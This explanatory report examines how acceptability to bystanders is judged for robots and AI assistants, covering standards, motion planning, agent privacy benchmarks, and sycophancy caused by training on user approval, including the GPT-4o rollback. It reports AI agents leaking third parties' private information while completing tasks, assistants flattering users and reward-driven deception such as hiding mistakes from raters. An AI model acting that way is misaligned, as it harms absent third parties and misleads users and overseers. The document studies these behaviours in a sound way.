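Cutting the power makes most robot arms safer, but it can make a walking humanoid fall over. ISO is therefore drafting ISO 25785-1 for industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so the standard should be ready around mid-2028. It covers only workplaces that bar or restrict public access, and a later part will deal with installations.

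An IEEE study group with more than 60 participants (2025) found that most existing standards assume a robot that is fixed in place or stays upright without having to balance itself. According to The Robot Report, the group's recommendations include guidelines for interaction with people, covering interpretable behaviour and user training. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather, who led the group, argues that current standards also overlook robots' emotional influence and people without training.

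Another group, HRI4Humanoids, wants to standardize social behaviour directly. Its survey, HRI4Humanoids' *Towards Standards for Human-Robot Interaction for Humanoid Robots*, sets out seven areas for which it aims to write standard terms and technical specifications:

- distance from people
- touch
- eye movement and gaze
- pointing
- gestures, posture and facial expressions
- voice and other sounds
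- timing

These cover much of what people objected to in earlier experiments, such as how near a robot came or how it held its arms. But the group is mainly asking for input from experts in human interaction, behaviour recognition and humanoid robots. Someone who has worked beside a robot arm for ten years may not count as an expert in any of those fields, but probably knows a lot about which movements are hard to tolerate.

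The group also needs a way to test whatever it specifies. *Humanoids 2025 Workshop* (2025) lists how to measure the quality of human–robot interaction as an open research question. A newer IEEE project, approved in June 2026, covers safety and trust in people's relationships with robots but excludes manufacturing robots.

### Keeping out of a worker's way

Lasota and Shah (2015), in *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning on Close-Proximity Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested whether a robot that adapts its movements to the person beside it is better to work with. Participants did a shared task with such a robot and with a standard one that always took the shortest path.

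People finished the task 5.57% faster with the human-aware robot, and the distance between person and robot was 15.1% greater. The two spent 19.9% more time moving simultaneously. The robot was idle for 17.3% less time, and the person for 2.96% less. Participants also felt safer and more comfortable with the human-aware robot and were more satisfied with it as a teammate.

In a ten-minute task, 5.57% would save about 33 seconds. The shortest path is evidently not always the quickest when a person is working in the same space. The more comfortable robot was also the more productive one, which should help anyone trying to persuade an employer. But the experiment doesn't show how much comfort is worth when it slows the work. It also can't separate the effect of the extra distance from the effect of smoother teamwork, though people in the tea-order experiment felt no safer with legible motion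 than with predictable motion.

*Human-Aware Motion Planning for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* describes a planner that considers visibility as well as distance, giving a path a worse score if it takes the robot out of the person's sight. Visibility matters because a worker who can't see or predict an arm has to keep checking on it.

*Cobot Motion Planning Algorithm for Ensuring Human Safety Based on Behavioral Dynamics* cites research in which operators' mental workload rose when they perceived a robot as unreliable or unpredictable, apparently because they put more effort into making sure it was doing the right thing. In *Improved Mutual Understanding for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Grushko, Vysocký and colleagues (2021) write that in factories where the work varies a lot, workers feel anxious when a robot arm changes course and comes closer, because they don't know where it is going.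 They combine human-aware planning with devices that communicate the arm's planned path through touch.

An employer could easily miss this strain, because a worker may assemble as many parts as before but go home exhausted from watching the arm. Short experiments can miss it too, because an unpredictable robot is much easier to tolerate for an hour than for eight hours a day. Héraïz-Bekkis and colleagues' participants, for example, didn't have to work with the erratic arm again the next day.

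### Scoring a robot with a person present

Developers usually train robots on demonstrations recorded with nobody else in the workspace. For *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) instead recorded 10,563 demonstrations, 164 hours in total, with a person always present. Operators remotely controlled a two-armed robot through 60 tasks. The person worked directly with the robot in a third of the tasks, worked separately in the same space in another third, and directed the robot in the rest, for instance by pointing.

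To score the trained robots, Song and colleagues divide each task into steps and ask three yes-or-no questions about every step the robot performs:

- **Manipulation:** did it move the object as required?
- **Workflow compliance:** did it act in the right order, in time with the person, or on the right cue?
- **Human safety:** did it avoid hitting the person or anything they were holding?

A trial counts as a success only if every answer is yes. A robot performing four steps must therefore pass 12 checks. If it had an independent 95% chance of passing each one, it would succeed in 54% of trials (0.95¹²).

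Robots trained with a person present had the largest advantage over those trained alone on tasks where robot and person worked side by side and the robot had to give way. Training with a person present also helped with new tasks. In shelf cleaning, a robot first trained this way succeeded in 60% of trials after 100 demonstrations of the task, while a robot without that training never exceeded 45%, even after 200. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference is only 12 successes against 9.

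The robots needed more than a person in the recordings to learn to behave acceptably around people. In an early version of a waste-sorting task, the operators paused the robot's arms when the person approached, and the robot trained on those recordings often hit the person. It learned to avoid the person once the operators pulled the arms back instead. The robot also acted before the person had pointed at anything. Song and colleagues fixed this by varying how long people waited before pointing.

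The workflow score counts some considerate behaviour as part of the task. A robot that starts dusting before its partner has cleared the shelf fails, even if the shelf ends up clean. But the score covers only behaviour that the designers thought to specify. The safety score records collisions, so a gripper that misses someone's hand by a centimetre scores the same as one that stays half a metre away. The operators pulled the arms back "decisively" to avoid collisions, and that movement could itself be startling.

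Song and colleagues did not report ratings from the person in the workspace. Even if they had, those ratings would be a poor substitute for ratings from a new employee who does not know when the robot is about to move, because the same operator took part in every evaluation trial and followed a set procedure.

### The worker who cannot walk away

A worker who dislikes the robot arm at their workstation can't avoid it as easily as someone in a park can avoid a robot by taking another path. The worker may have to ask for a transfer, argue with a supervisor or give up their wages. If they keep working beside the arm, that is acceptance, but they may be staying more because they need the income than because they approve of the robot.

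Complaint rates have the same problem, because they depend on both how many people object and how many of those are willing to speak up. If two of the 100 people who work beside robots complain in a year, there might be 4 who object, half of whom complained, or 40, of whom only one in 20 did. Complaints could also fall when jobs become scarce, even if the robots haven't changed. And if the workers who mind most leave, a survey of those who remain will look better, as happens when households return their robots.

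Workers' behavior can be more revealing. If they keep bypassing a guard, which DGUV observes people tend to do, they are objecting to something, though perhaps only to the lost time. An employer could also compare transfer requests and sick leave at similar workstations with and without robots. The best evidence would come from letting workers choose between two such stations with the same pay and hours. If 30 out of 40 chose the one without a robot, that would be stronger evidence than a year without complaints, provided the work was otherwise similar.

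Consulting workers can reveal objections that separation distances and force limits would not detect. For example, a warehouse robot might bring a picker a new bin every eight seconds, or 450 an hour. Even if the robot never comes within two metres of the picker and its movements are easy to predict, the picker could still find it intolerable because it sets the pace of work.

Consultation is most useful before the employer buys the robot, when changing the layout or choosing another machine is still cheap. Workers know where they lean to reach a dropped part and when the aisles get crowded, which a planner working from a floor plan may not know. Workers will also disagree about the robot. For example, someone with a bad back may want one that a colleague finds unnerving.

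Workers may be just as guarded in a meeting with their manager as they are about making complaints, so they would probably speak more frankly in anonymous surveys or through elected representatives. Even then, an employer can consult workers and still install a robot they object to. Anyone who cites a consultation as evidence that workers find a robot acceptable should therefore be able to show what the workers objected to and what the employer changed as a result.

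## People affected by someone else's AI assistant

People affected by someone else's AI assistant may never find out that it exists, whereas a worker beside a robot arm can see the arm and usually knows who installed it. A bystander to an assistant is anyone whose words, time or personal details it uses while working for somebody else. Physical distance isn't part of the definition because the assistant has no body. Bystanders include people in a meeting that an AI note-taker transcribes, strangers in view of someone's smart glasses, the recipient of an email that an assistant wrote, a receptionist it phones, and a colleague whose news is in the user's inbox.

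Such encounters become more common as assistants turn into agents, which act through other software as well as answering questions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes "dots", agents that run continuously, each with its own computer, and work across the apps a user connects. Users set the goals and limits, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. If a user connects an email account, the dot can presumably read messages from hundreds of other people, who had no say in those goals or limits.

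### Legibility, predictability and comfort without a body

A person watching a robot arm needs to know which cup it is reaching for, but a person dealing with someone else's assistant needs to know whether it is an AI, who it is acting for and why. They may learn one of these without the others. For example, an AI assistant might phone a clinic, tell the receptionist that it is an AI, and ask whether a certain nurse works on Tuesdays. The receptionist still wouldn't know whether it was calling for a patient or for the nurse's violent ex-husband.

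People watching a robot arm can eventually tell its goal, because they see which cup it picks up. Someone who receives a message may never be able to tell whether a person or an AI wrote it. Suppose a recipient thinks there is a 30% chance that an agent wrote an email. If an agent and a person are equally likely to have produced every sentence, Bayes' rule leaves the probability at 30% however far the recipient reads. Better motion planning can make an arm's goal clearer, but there is no equivalent for such an email, so the agent or its developer has to state that an AI is writing. Timing matters too, as it does for the arm, because a receptionist who learns at the start of a call that the caller is an AI can still decide how much to say, while one who learns at the end cannot.

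Telling the other party more can also reveal private information about the user. An assistant that cancels a restaurant booking "for Maria, who is in hospital" explains the cancellation but tells a stranger about her health. A robot that shows which cup it will pick up reveals nothing comparable about its owner, so its designers don't face this conflict.

Predictability is harder to carry over to AI assistants because it depends on an observer who already knows the goal, and usually only the user knows an assistant's instructions. A user who types "sort out my Thursday" may expect a list of suggestions and be surprised when the assistant moves a meeting with six other people. Those six people never saw the instruction, so they have to rely on social norms, comparing the assistant's behaviour with how people in their office normally rearrange meetings.

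Assistants also behave less consistently than the motion planners described earlier. *AgentCIScope* (2026), which tests whether agents disclose information they should withhold, found that repeating each task five times raised the leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points, so an agent that passes a test once can still fail it later. If every task had the same independent 20% chance of a leak, agents would leak at least once in five attempts on 67% of tasks, a rise of 47 points. The smaller observed rise suggests that, unless the starting rates were very low or very high, agents leak nearly every time on some tasks and almost never on others.

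Comfort near a robot depends on things like distance, speed and noise, whereas an assistant intrudes by taking up people's time, contacting them at the wrong moment or recording them. For example, an agent trying to book one dinner table could phone 40 restaurants. At two minutes a call, that would take 80 minutes of staff time, and the user might not notice. Each restaurant loses only two minutes, but one that gets 100 such calls a day spends more than three hours answering them. The restaurant can't avoid these calls the way a pedestrian can step around a robot, because any caller might be an ordinary customer.

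The comparison between robots and AI assistants fails most seriously when people don't know what is happening. Someone near a noisy robot will probably notice any discomfort at once, but a person who doesn't know their remarks are being transcribed may feel entirely at ease, then object months later when a manager searches for their name. Their comfort at the time is therefore almost no evidence that they accept the recording.

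### Contextual integrity

Contextual integrity, a concept from privacy research, is more suitable for assistants. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed it in 2004 to explain what people object to when they complain about privacy violations. *Loose Lips* (2026) summarizes the idea: sharing information is a violation only when it breaks the norms of the setting the information came from. For example, patients expect a physician to have their medical data, but they wouldn't expect a bank loan officer to have it.

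Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it is about, the type of information, and the conditions under which it is shared (for instance, in confidence or in return for a service). Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. This explains why someone who has told a dozen people about an illness can still have good reason to be angry when a thirteenth finds out, which a simple division into public and secret information can't explain.

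Suppose a client emails Priya to ask why a report is late, and Priya tells her assistant to reply with an explanation and a new date. Her inbox has a message from Daniel, the colleague doing the analysis, saying that he has started chemotherapy and will be away until the 14th. The assistant apologizes to the client, explains that Daniel is having chemotherapy, and promises the report for the 16th.

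| Message | Recipient | What it reveals about Daniel | Purpose | Fits the norms of the office? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel's email | Priya | He is having chemotherapy and will be back on the 14th | To let her plan the work | Yes |
| The assistant's reply | The client | He is having chemotherapy | To explain a delay | No |
| A more discreet reply | The client | Nothing beyond a colleague's absence | To explain a delay | Yes |

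The assistant's reply is accurate, polite and addressed to the right person, and it answers the client's question. The client may appreciate its frankness. Priya asked for an explanation and got one, so she may well approve too, and developers train assistants partly on users' approval. Daniel has the clearest reason to object, but he didn't receive the email and may never learn of it. The discreet reply would have served Priya and the client just as well.

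A filter that blocked every medical detail would prevent this mistake but cause others. For example, the assistant might later have to help Priya arrange sick pay for Daniel, and human resources would need to know that he is ill. Leaving out the word "chemotherapy" isn't always enough either. If the client knows that Priya has only one analyst, a reply about "a colleague on long-term medical leave" would reveal most of what Daniel would want to keep private.

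Contextual integrity works best where people agree about the norms, but people have had little time to agree on whether a colleague's software may read an email they send. Before Priya's assistant drafts a reply, it may have sent Daniel's message to the servers of the company that runs the model, and some people in Daniel's position would also object to that. A test that checks only the reply would miss this transfer.

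Existing norms can also be bad. In an office where everyone gossips about illness, telling one more colleague follows local custom, but Daniel has just as much reason to mind. Nissenbaum proposes evaluating a norm by whether it serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting. That requires much more judgement from an assistant, or whoever tests it, than comparing a message with what people usually do.

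### Agents that finish the job and leak

Researchers have built several tests around this idea. AgentCIScope traces them back to PrivacyLens (2024), which studied the privacy risks of language models acting as agents, and PrivaCI-Bench (2025), which based its evaluation on written policies. Later tests measure both what the agent discloses and how well it does its task.

*CI-Work* (2026) covers office tasks. It has 125 scenarios, each normally with four facts that the recipient needs and four sensitive facts that the agent should leave out. The models violated the norms in 15.80% (DeepSeek-R1) to 50.87% (Grok-3) of cases. The highest leakage rate was lower, at 26.66%, presumably because leakage measures the share of sensitive facts disclosed, while a single disclosed fact is enough for a violation.

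Models that passed on more of what the recipient needed also tended to leak more private information, with a correlation of 0.40. For example, an assistant that copies most of an email thread into its reply will include private facts along with the useful ones. But the correlation accounts for only about 16% of the variation in leakage, so a model doesn't have to leak more to be helpful.

*Capable but Careless* (2026) shows this more clearly for agents that operate a computer as a person would. They averaged 68.8% for task success and 67.9% for leakage.

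| Test | Systems | Task success | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Capable but Careless* | All agents, on average | 68.8% | 67.9% |
| *Capable but Careless* | Claude Opus 4.7 | Above 75% | 14.0% of attempted tasks |
| *Capable but Careless* | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Above 75% | 98.3% of attempted tasks |
| *CI-Work* | Models doing office tasks | More needed facts conveyed went with more leakage | Up to 26.66% |

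Claude Opus 4.7 was the only agent with task success above 75% that leaked in fewer than 50% of attempted tasks. A buyer who compared the most successful agents by task success alone could have chosen one that leaked almost every time.

The rates for individual agents count only attempted tasks, because an agent that refuses to do anything can't leak. Suppose one agent refuses half its tasks and leaks in all the others, while a second attempts everything and leaks half the time. Both have a raw leakage rate of 50%, but the first leaks in 100% of the tasks it attempts. *Capable but Careless* found two agents with similar raw rates that differed in this way. The raw rate would make the first kind look safer than it is to a company that planned to make it refuse less often.

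Models have become more capable since these tests, but the problem remains. In an example from AgentCIScope, someone in human resources asked an agent using GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from autumn 2026, to send an update about a job candidate using information from Gmail and Google Docs. The agent's message violated contextual integrity.

*PrivacyFlow* (2026) found that, in tasks with several steps, most leaks happened when the agent completed a step successfully but shared more than the recipients were authorized to know. It therefore changed the planning stage so that, before acting, the agent considers who will receive each piece of information and what they could infer from it. This cut privacy failures per step by 53% to 80%, but the agents also did their tasks somewhat less well, to a degree that depended on the model.

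A cut of that size still leaves a lot of leaks in a long task. If an agent originally leaked on 20% of steps, the planner would reduce that to between 4% and 9.4%. Over ten independent steps, the chance of at least one leak would fall from 89% to between 34% and 63%, which Daniel would probably still find too high.

Leaks can also happen when two assistants talk to each other. If Priya's assistant negotiates a new deadline with the client's assistant, the client's assistant may ask several times why the work can't be finished sooner, and each answer is another chance to mention Daniel. *Loose Lips* studies this kind of dialogue, including whether leakage depends on the prompt, the model family and the number of turns. Priya, the client and Daniel might all be unaware of the conversation, whereas a person in a corridor can see two robots pass each other.

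All these scores depend on someone's judgement of the norms. For CI-Work, the researchers curated 25 starting scenarios and used a language model to develop another 100. GPT-5.2 then wrote the details and evaluated the results. The scores therefore partly reflect a language model's estimate of what people in an office would tolerate. SocRATES similarly used a model's description of how a robot ought to behave. A direct test of acceptability would show people messages that reveal something about them and ask how they would feel if a colleague's assistant had sent those messages. Their answers would differ, since some cancer patients tell everyone about their diagnosis. An assistant that has no information about a person's wishes would have to allow for people who are more private.

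### Smart glasses and note-takers

People near someone else's recording device are the closest software equivalent to physical bystanders. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a research survey, describes a wearable speech recorder called MeMic. In one study, 150 people judged its acceptability from videos. On some measures of privacy and social fear, they favoured a version that recorded only when triggered by speech over one that recorded continuously. Another 12 people took part in a short technical test.

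The preference makes sense because a recorder that is usually off collects less. But people can prefer one recorder to another without wanting either at their table, just as people who chose between two home robots might have refused both. The 150 people also judged the device from a video, not after telling a friend something it might have stored. A real conversation would be a harder test for a device with a visible recording indicator, because the person confiding in a friend would have to see the indicator and know what it means before speaking.

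Another study in the survey, *In Focus, Out of Privacy*, used two-week diaries and interviews to study how people who wear camera glasses record around others, how they make people aware of it, and who they think is responsible for privacy. This method can reveal habits that a laboratory study would miss, but it describes each encounter from the wearer's side, and a wearer may report that nobody minded just because nobody complained.

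*Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a survey design in which, for each scenario, bystanders rate from 1 to 7 how much they need certain information and protective measures, and wearers rate how willing they are to provide them. If bystanders gave a measure an average of 6 and wearers gave it 4, the difference would be 2. This difference should be interpreted carefully because needing something and being willing to provide it are different attitudes, and two points may not mean the same on both scales. The ratings are more useful for finding the protections that bystanders want most and wearers are least willing to offer.

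The same survey asks bystanders what they would do if they discovered that someone was recording them. The options include doing nothing, trying to avoid the camera, showing discomfort through gestures, and asking the person to stop. All but the first require effort from the bystander, as does stepping aside for a robot that won't give way. Bystanders can respond in these ways only if they notice the recording, which can be harder to notice than a cleaning robot blocking the toilets.

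These results may not carry over to AI note-takers in meetings. A note-taker is often easier to notice than a camera in a pair of glasses, because it can appear by name in the list of participants, but it can be much harder to refuse. Someone who doesn't want a stranger's glasses to film them can turn away. An employee whose manager has invited the note-taker would have to interrupt the meeting to object, and might look as if they had something to hide, so their silence is poor evidence that they approve.

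The note-taker also changes who receives people's words. A blunt remark made to five colleagues in a room can end up in a searchable transcript that the software emails to everyone on the invitation, including a client who left after ten minutes. An accurate transcript means the note-taker has done its job correctly, but greater accuracy makes this problem worse. An evaluator could ask participants to rate the note-taker's acceptability after the meeting and again after they have seen the transcript and the list of recipients. A large drop between the two ratings would show that the first depended on participants not knowing what the transcript contained or who received it.

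### What developers ask of their models

The documents developers publish on how their models should behave include some rules about people other than the user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm "to users or others" as a goal, but forty unwanted phone calls probably don't count as serious harm.

The current version, from October 2026, sets a broader standard. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), one of its five values is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. Priya's request is such a situation because she never mentioned Daniel's diagnosis.

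Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the new Spec also includes contextual integrity by name. A model should not use information merely because it is available, and what suits a private answer to the user may not belong in an email or a shared document. In the Spec's example, a woman has told the model that she is pregnant, and the model must not reveal this in a draft to her colleagues. This protects the user, who can read the draft and delete the sentence herself. Daniel is in a weaker position because he never sees the draft, so his case would have tested the principle better.

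Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes a similar complaint about the new examples in general, many of which he thinks have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. He also notes that root, the Spec's highest level, now puts more emphasis on not exposing private personal information. But the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions has moved down to user level, where a user can explicitly override it. He passes on an AI model's assessment that this changes little in practice, given what users could already do.

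If this reading is correct, bystanders have stronger protection against exposure of their private information than against nuisance. Priya shouldn't be able to authorize her assistant to publish Daniel's medical records. But a user who doesn't care how many restaurants an agent calls may be able to waive the rule about side effects, even though most of the burden falls on the staff who answer the phones. The value of care might still restrain the agent, depending on how much weight the model gives to people who can't instruct it.

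The January 2026 version of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* calls the people whose instructions Claude models should act on "principals". Claude should treat instructions from anyone else, such as a sentence in an email it reads, as information, not orders, but should still show those people decency and care. The document's professional standards for Claude include not harming or deceiving third parties on a principal's behalf. Claude must also never deny being an AI when someone sincerely and directly asks.

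That last rule would help a receptionist who suspects that a caller is an AI, but not one who never thinks to ask. It also doesn't require the AI to say whom it is calling for. The rule against harming third parties clearly covers Daniel if telling the client counts as harming him, but the model has to judge whether it does. OpenAI's document gives a more specific principle for his case. Mowshowitz describes the broader difference by saying that OpenAI uses rules of action, while Anthropic emphasizes character and virtue. Claude Opus 4.7's low leakage rate doesn't show that Anthropic's approach works better, because the models in that test differed in many ways besides their guiding documents.

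Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents describe, so a clause about third parties only sets out intended behaviour. Someone still has to check the model's behaviour with the people it affects.

On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide the development of its own MAI models from 2027. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the code's focus as human control over very capable AI, and *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Microsoft has joined calls for responsible AI that remains under human control. Such control protects bystanders from an assistant that ignores everyone's wishes, but not necessarily from one that follows its user's wishes exactly. Priya could read every draft, correct any sentence and stop her assistant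 at any moment, and still approve the email about Daniel because she was in a hurry and it looked fine to her.

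## What happens when approval is the training goal

If Priya gives a thumbs-up after her assistant explains Daniel's absence to the client, the developer may use that rating to train the next version, but Daniel has no way to rate the explanation.

Developers can build a system for some purpose and then test it by asking people whether they like what it does, or they can make approval the training goal and repeatedly adjust the system to raise its ratings. High ratings are weaker evidence of quality in the second case, because the adjustments favour anything that raises ratings, whether or not it makes the system better. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people turn it into a target.

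### How ratings become behaviour

Developers usually start with a model that has learned from huge amounts of text, then train it on examples of good answers. To train it on ratings, they show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving every answer a score, r. In the standard version, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

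$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The assistant then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often add a penalty, of strength β, for straying from the assistant's original behaviour. If π₀(y) is the original probability of answer y, training that worked perfectly would change it to

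$$\pi(y)\propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose Ben asks whether he was wrong to skip his sister's graduation. Before training, the assistant is equally likely to give a candid answer or a flattering one, and raters prefer the flattering one 60% of the time. The flattering answer's score is therefore higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With β at 1, the trained assistant flatters Ben 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. With β at 0.2, it flatters him 88% of the time, and at 0.1, 98%. As a test result, 60% would show only a mild preference for flattery, but training on that preference can produce an assistant that flatters nearly every time.

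Training on ratings could produce deception that no engineer chose, whereas an engineer who wants deceptive robot motion has to choose a decoy. The reward model has no record of why people preferred an answer, so a correct fact, a warm tone and a convenient omission all count the same if they raise the score. Raters may also approve of things they would reject if they could see more. Someone rating the assistant's answer to Ben might think less of it if they knew the assistant would tell his sister she was right too. A household robot trained on ratings of short videos could learn to leave broken plates at the back of the cupboard, out of the camera's view.

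### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how approval helped to make a widely used assistant noticeably more sycophantic, meaning prone to flatter users or agree with them excessively. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. At the time, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

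The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the reward. OpenAI already used a mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answer. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks had probably made the problem worse.

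The results of OpenAI's pre-launch tests mostly looked good. In an A/B test, a small trial with real users, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged it. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that it was worrying to see OpenAI deploy a model whose goals were so different from the ones it wanted.

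The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because OpenAI's A/B tests draw partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up in training, they will do the same in the test. In its first statement, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let testers' doubts block a release even when the A/B results look good.

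### Advice about people who aren't there

Ben's sister isn't part of his conversation with the assistant, but its advice may determine whether he apologizes to her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of advice in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first gave 11 models three sets of prompts: general requests for advice, posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and statements describing harmful actions, such as lying about when the writer had sent some documents.

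On average, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This is probably a gap in percentage points, since a relative increase can't be calculated from the human rate of zero for the Reddit posts. The models endorsed the user in 51% of those posts. The human rate was zero because Cheng and colleagues deliberately picked posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, so the Reddit comparison shows how often models side with people the forum condemned, not how they treat quarrels in general.

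The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute and read a single reply. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a model over eight turns. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with those who got disapproving ones.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
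|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with the reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real dispute, live conversation | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones. But participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality, trusted their source more, and were more willing to use it again. Those who thought an AI had written the reply trusted it less than those who thought a person had, but it influenced them just as much, so telling users they are talking to an AI may not protect them.

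The experiments had no neutral condition. According to the study's 2025 preprint, the researchers instructed one model in the live conversations to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. Some of the difference may therefore come from the critical model making people more apologetic, rather than from the flattering one making them less so. Some people who described real conflicts may also have been in the right and owed nobody an apology. The imagined disputes are better evidence of harm because the forum had judged those users to be at fault, although that judgement is only one community's opinion.

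The sycophantic replies were also significantly less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view. Ben enjoys the answer, rates it highly and comes back, so the developer gains a satisfied user, while his sister is still waiting for an apology. If training counts only Ben's approval, her loss has no effect on the reward model.

### Measurements from late 2026

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested directly whether a model would tell both Ben and his sister that they were right. They took 1,000 disputes, each written once from each side, and asked the model whether the writer was at fault. They call it moral sycophancy when the model clears both writers in a dispute. They also scored replies to 1,000 other posts for emotional validation, softened criticism and acceptance of the writer's version of events.

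Most earlier studies had tested models through the programming interface developers use. Klem and Peters collected 57,000 responses to compare that interface with the websites the public uses.

| Assistant | Sycophantic, programming interface | Sycophantic, public website |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

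These totals combine all four kinds of sycophancy, and some of the behavior they include, such as softened criticism, may be ordinary tact. Moral sycophancy is harder to excuse as tact. DeepSeek cleared both sides of blame in 82.3% of disputes through the programming interface and 43% on its website, while ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on its website than through the interface. Anyone who tests a model only through the programming interface could therefore badly misjudge what the public gets. None of these models is its developer's newest, so current rates may differ.

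Ratings also seem to be a poor guide to accuracy. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: a baseline with no special instructions, an "objective" version told to put accuracy before agreement, one told to be mildly sycophantic, and one told to be strongly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept challenging its answers to factual questions, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

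About 400 people then each used one of the versions to discuss policy questions or get feedback on emails. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their ratings of the baseline and the strongly sycophantic version did not differ significantly, even though the two were more than 50 points apart in accuracy under pressure. The quality of the finished emails did not differ significantly between versions. The participants never saw the factual test, and discussing opinions and emails gave them few chances to notice a model abandoning a correct answer. Their ratings reflected how pleasant the conversation was, but a developer could easily mistake them for evidence of reliability.

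### Are the ratings to blame?

Two other studies from autumn 2026 complicate the idea that models flatter people because raters reward flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) examined three collections of human ratings, scoring how far each answer agreed with the user and noting whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the answer that agreed more with the user than the one that agreed less.

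| Collection | Raters | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters from five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak, and it is often strongest where agreement is appropriate. But Chatbot Arena's users clearly favoured answers that accepted invalid moral claims, whereas Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured answers that did not.

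Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models after each stage of training, using three measures of sycophancy. After learning from example answers, but before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. It made two of the models less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure.

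The earlier calculation with Ben is therefore a worst case. It assumes that two answers differ only in flattery, whereas real raters also reward accuracy and clarity, which can favor the less flattering answer. Yang and colleagues' results also don't completely rule out approval as a cause of sycophancy. OpenAI says its own example answers come from people or existing models, and a model already trained on ratings could pass on habits through the examples it writes. Removing ratings from training probably wouldn't remove sycophancy, but the GPT-4o update suggests that adding more of them carelessly can make it worse.

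### Robots that win trust by looking harmless

A company that shows shoppers ten robot faces and builds the one they like best is manually optimizing for approval. A robot's looks can win trust before anyone has seen what it can do. Pagliarani and colleagues add that carefully selected demonstration videos can do the same, though they did not test the videos' effect. They suggest that large eyes and soft features win trust partly because people have learned from decades of fiction to associate them with kindness. They call trust won this way "borrowed, not earned", and warn that high expectations make disappointment sharper when the robot fails.

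There is better evidence that cuteness affects how people feel. In *The ‘Aww’ Factor* (2026), Perugia, Ankersmit and colleagues had 156 people rate the cuteness of 251 robots and the emotions they aroused, and another 152 people rate how much they wanted to take care of them. Cuter robots aroused more positive emotions, fewer negative ones and a stronger wish to care for them. The effect on trust is less certain. Of three earlier experiments the paper reviews, two found that people trusted robots with baby-like features more, and one found no difference. Another study it cites found that cuteness increased people's initial interest in a robot but not their acceptance of it, so cuteness may increase sales more than daily use.

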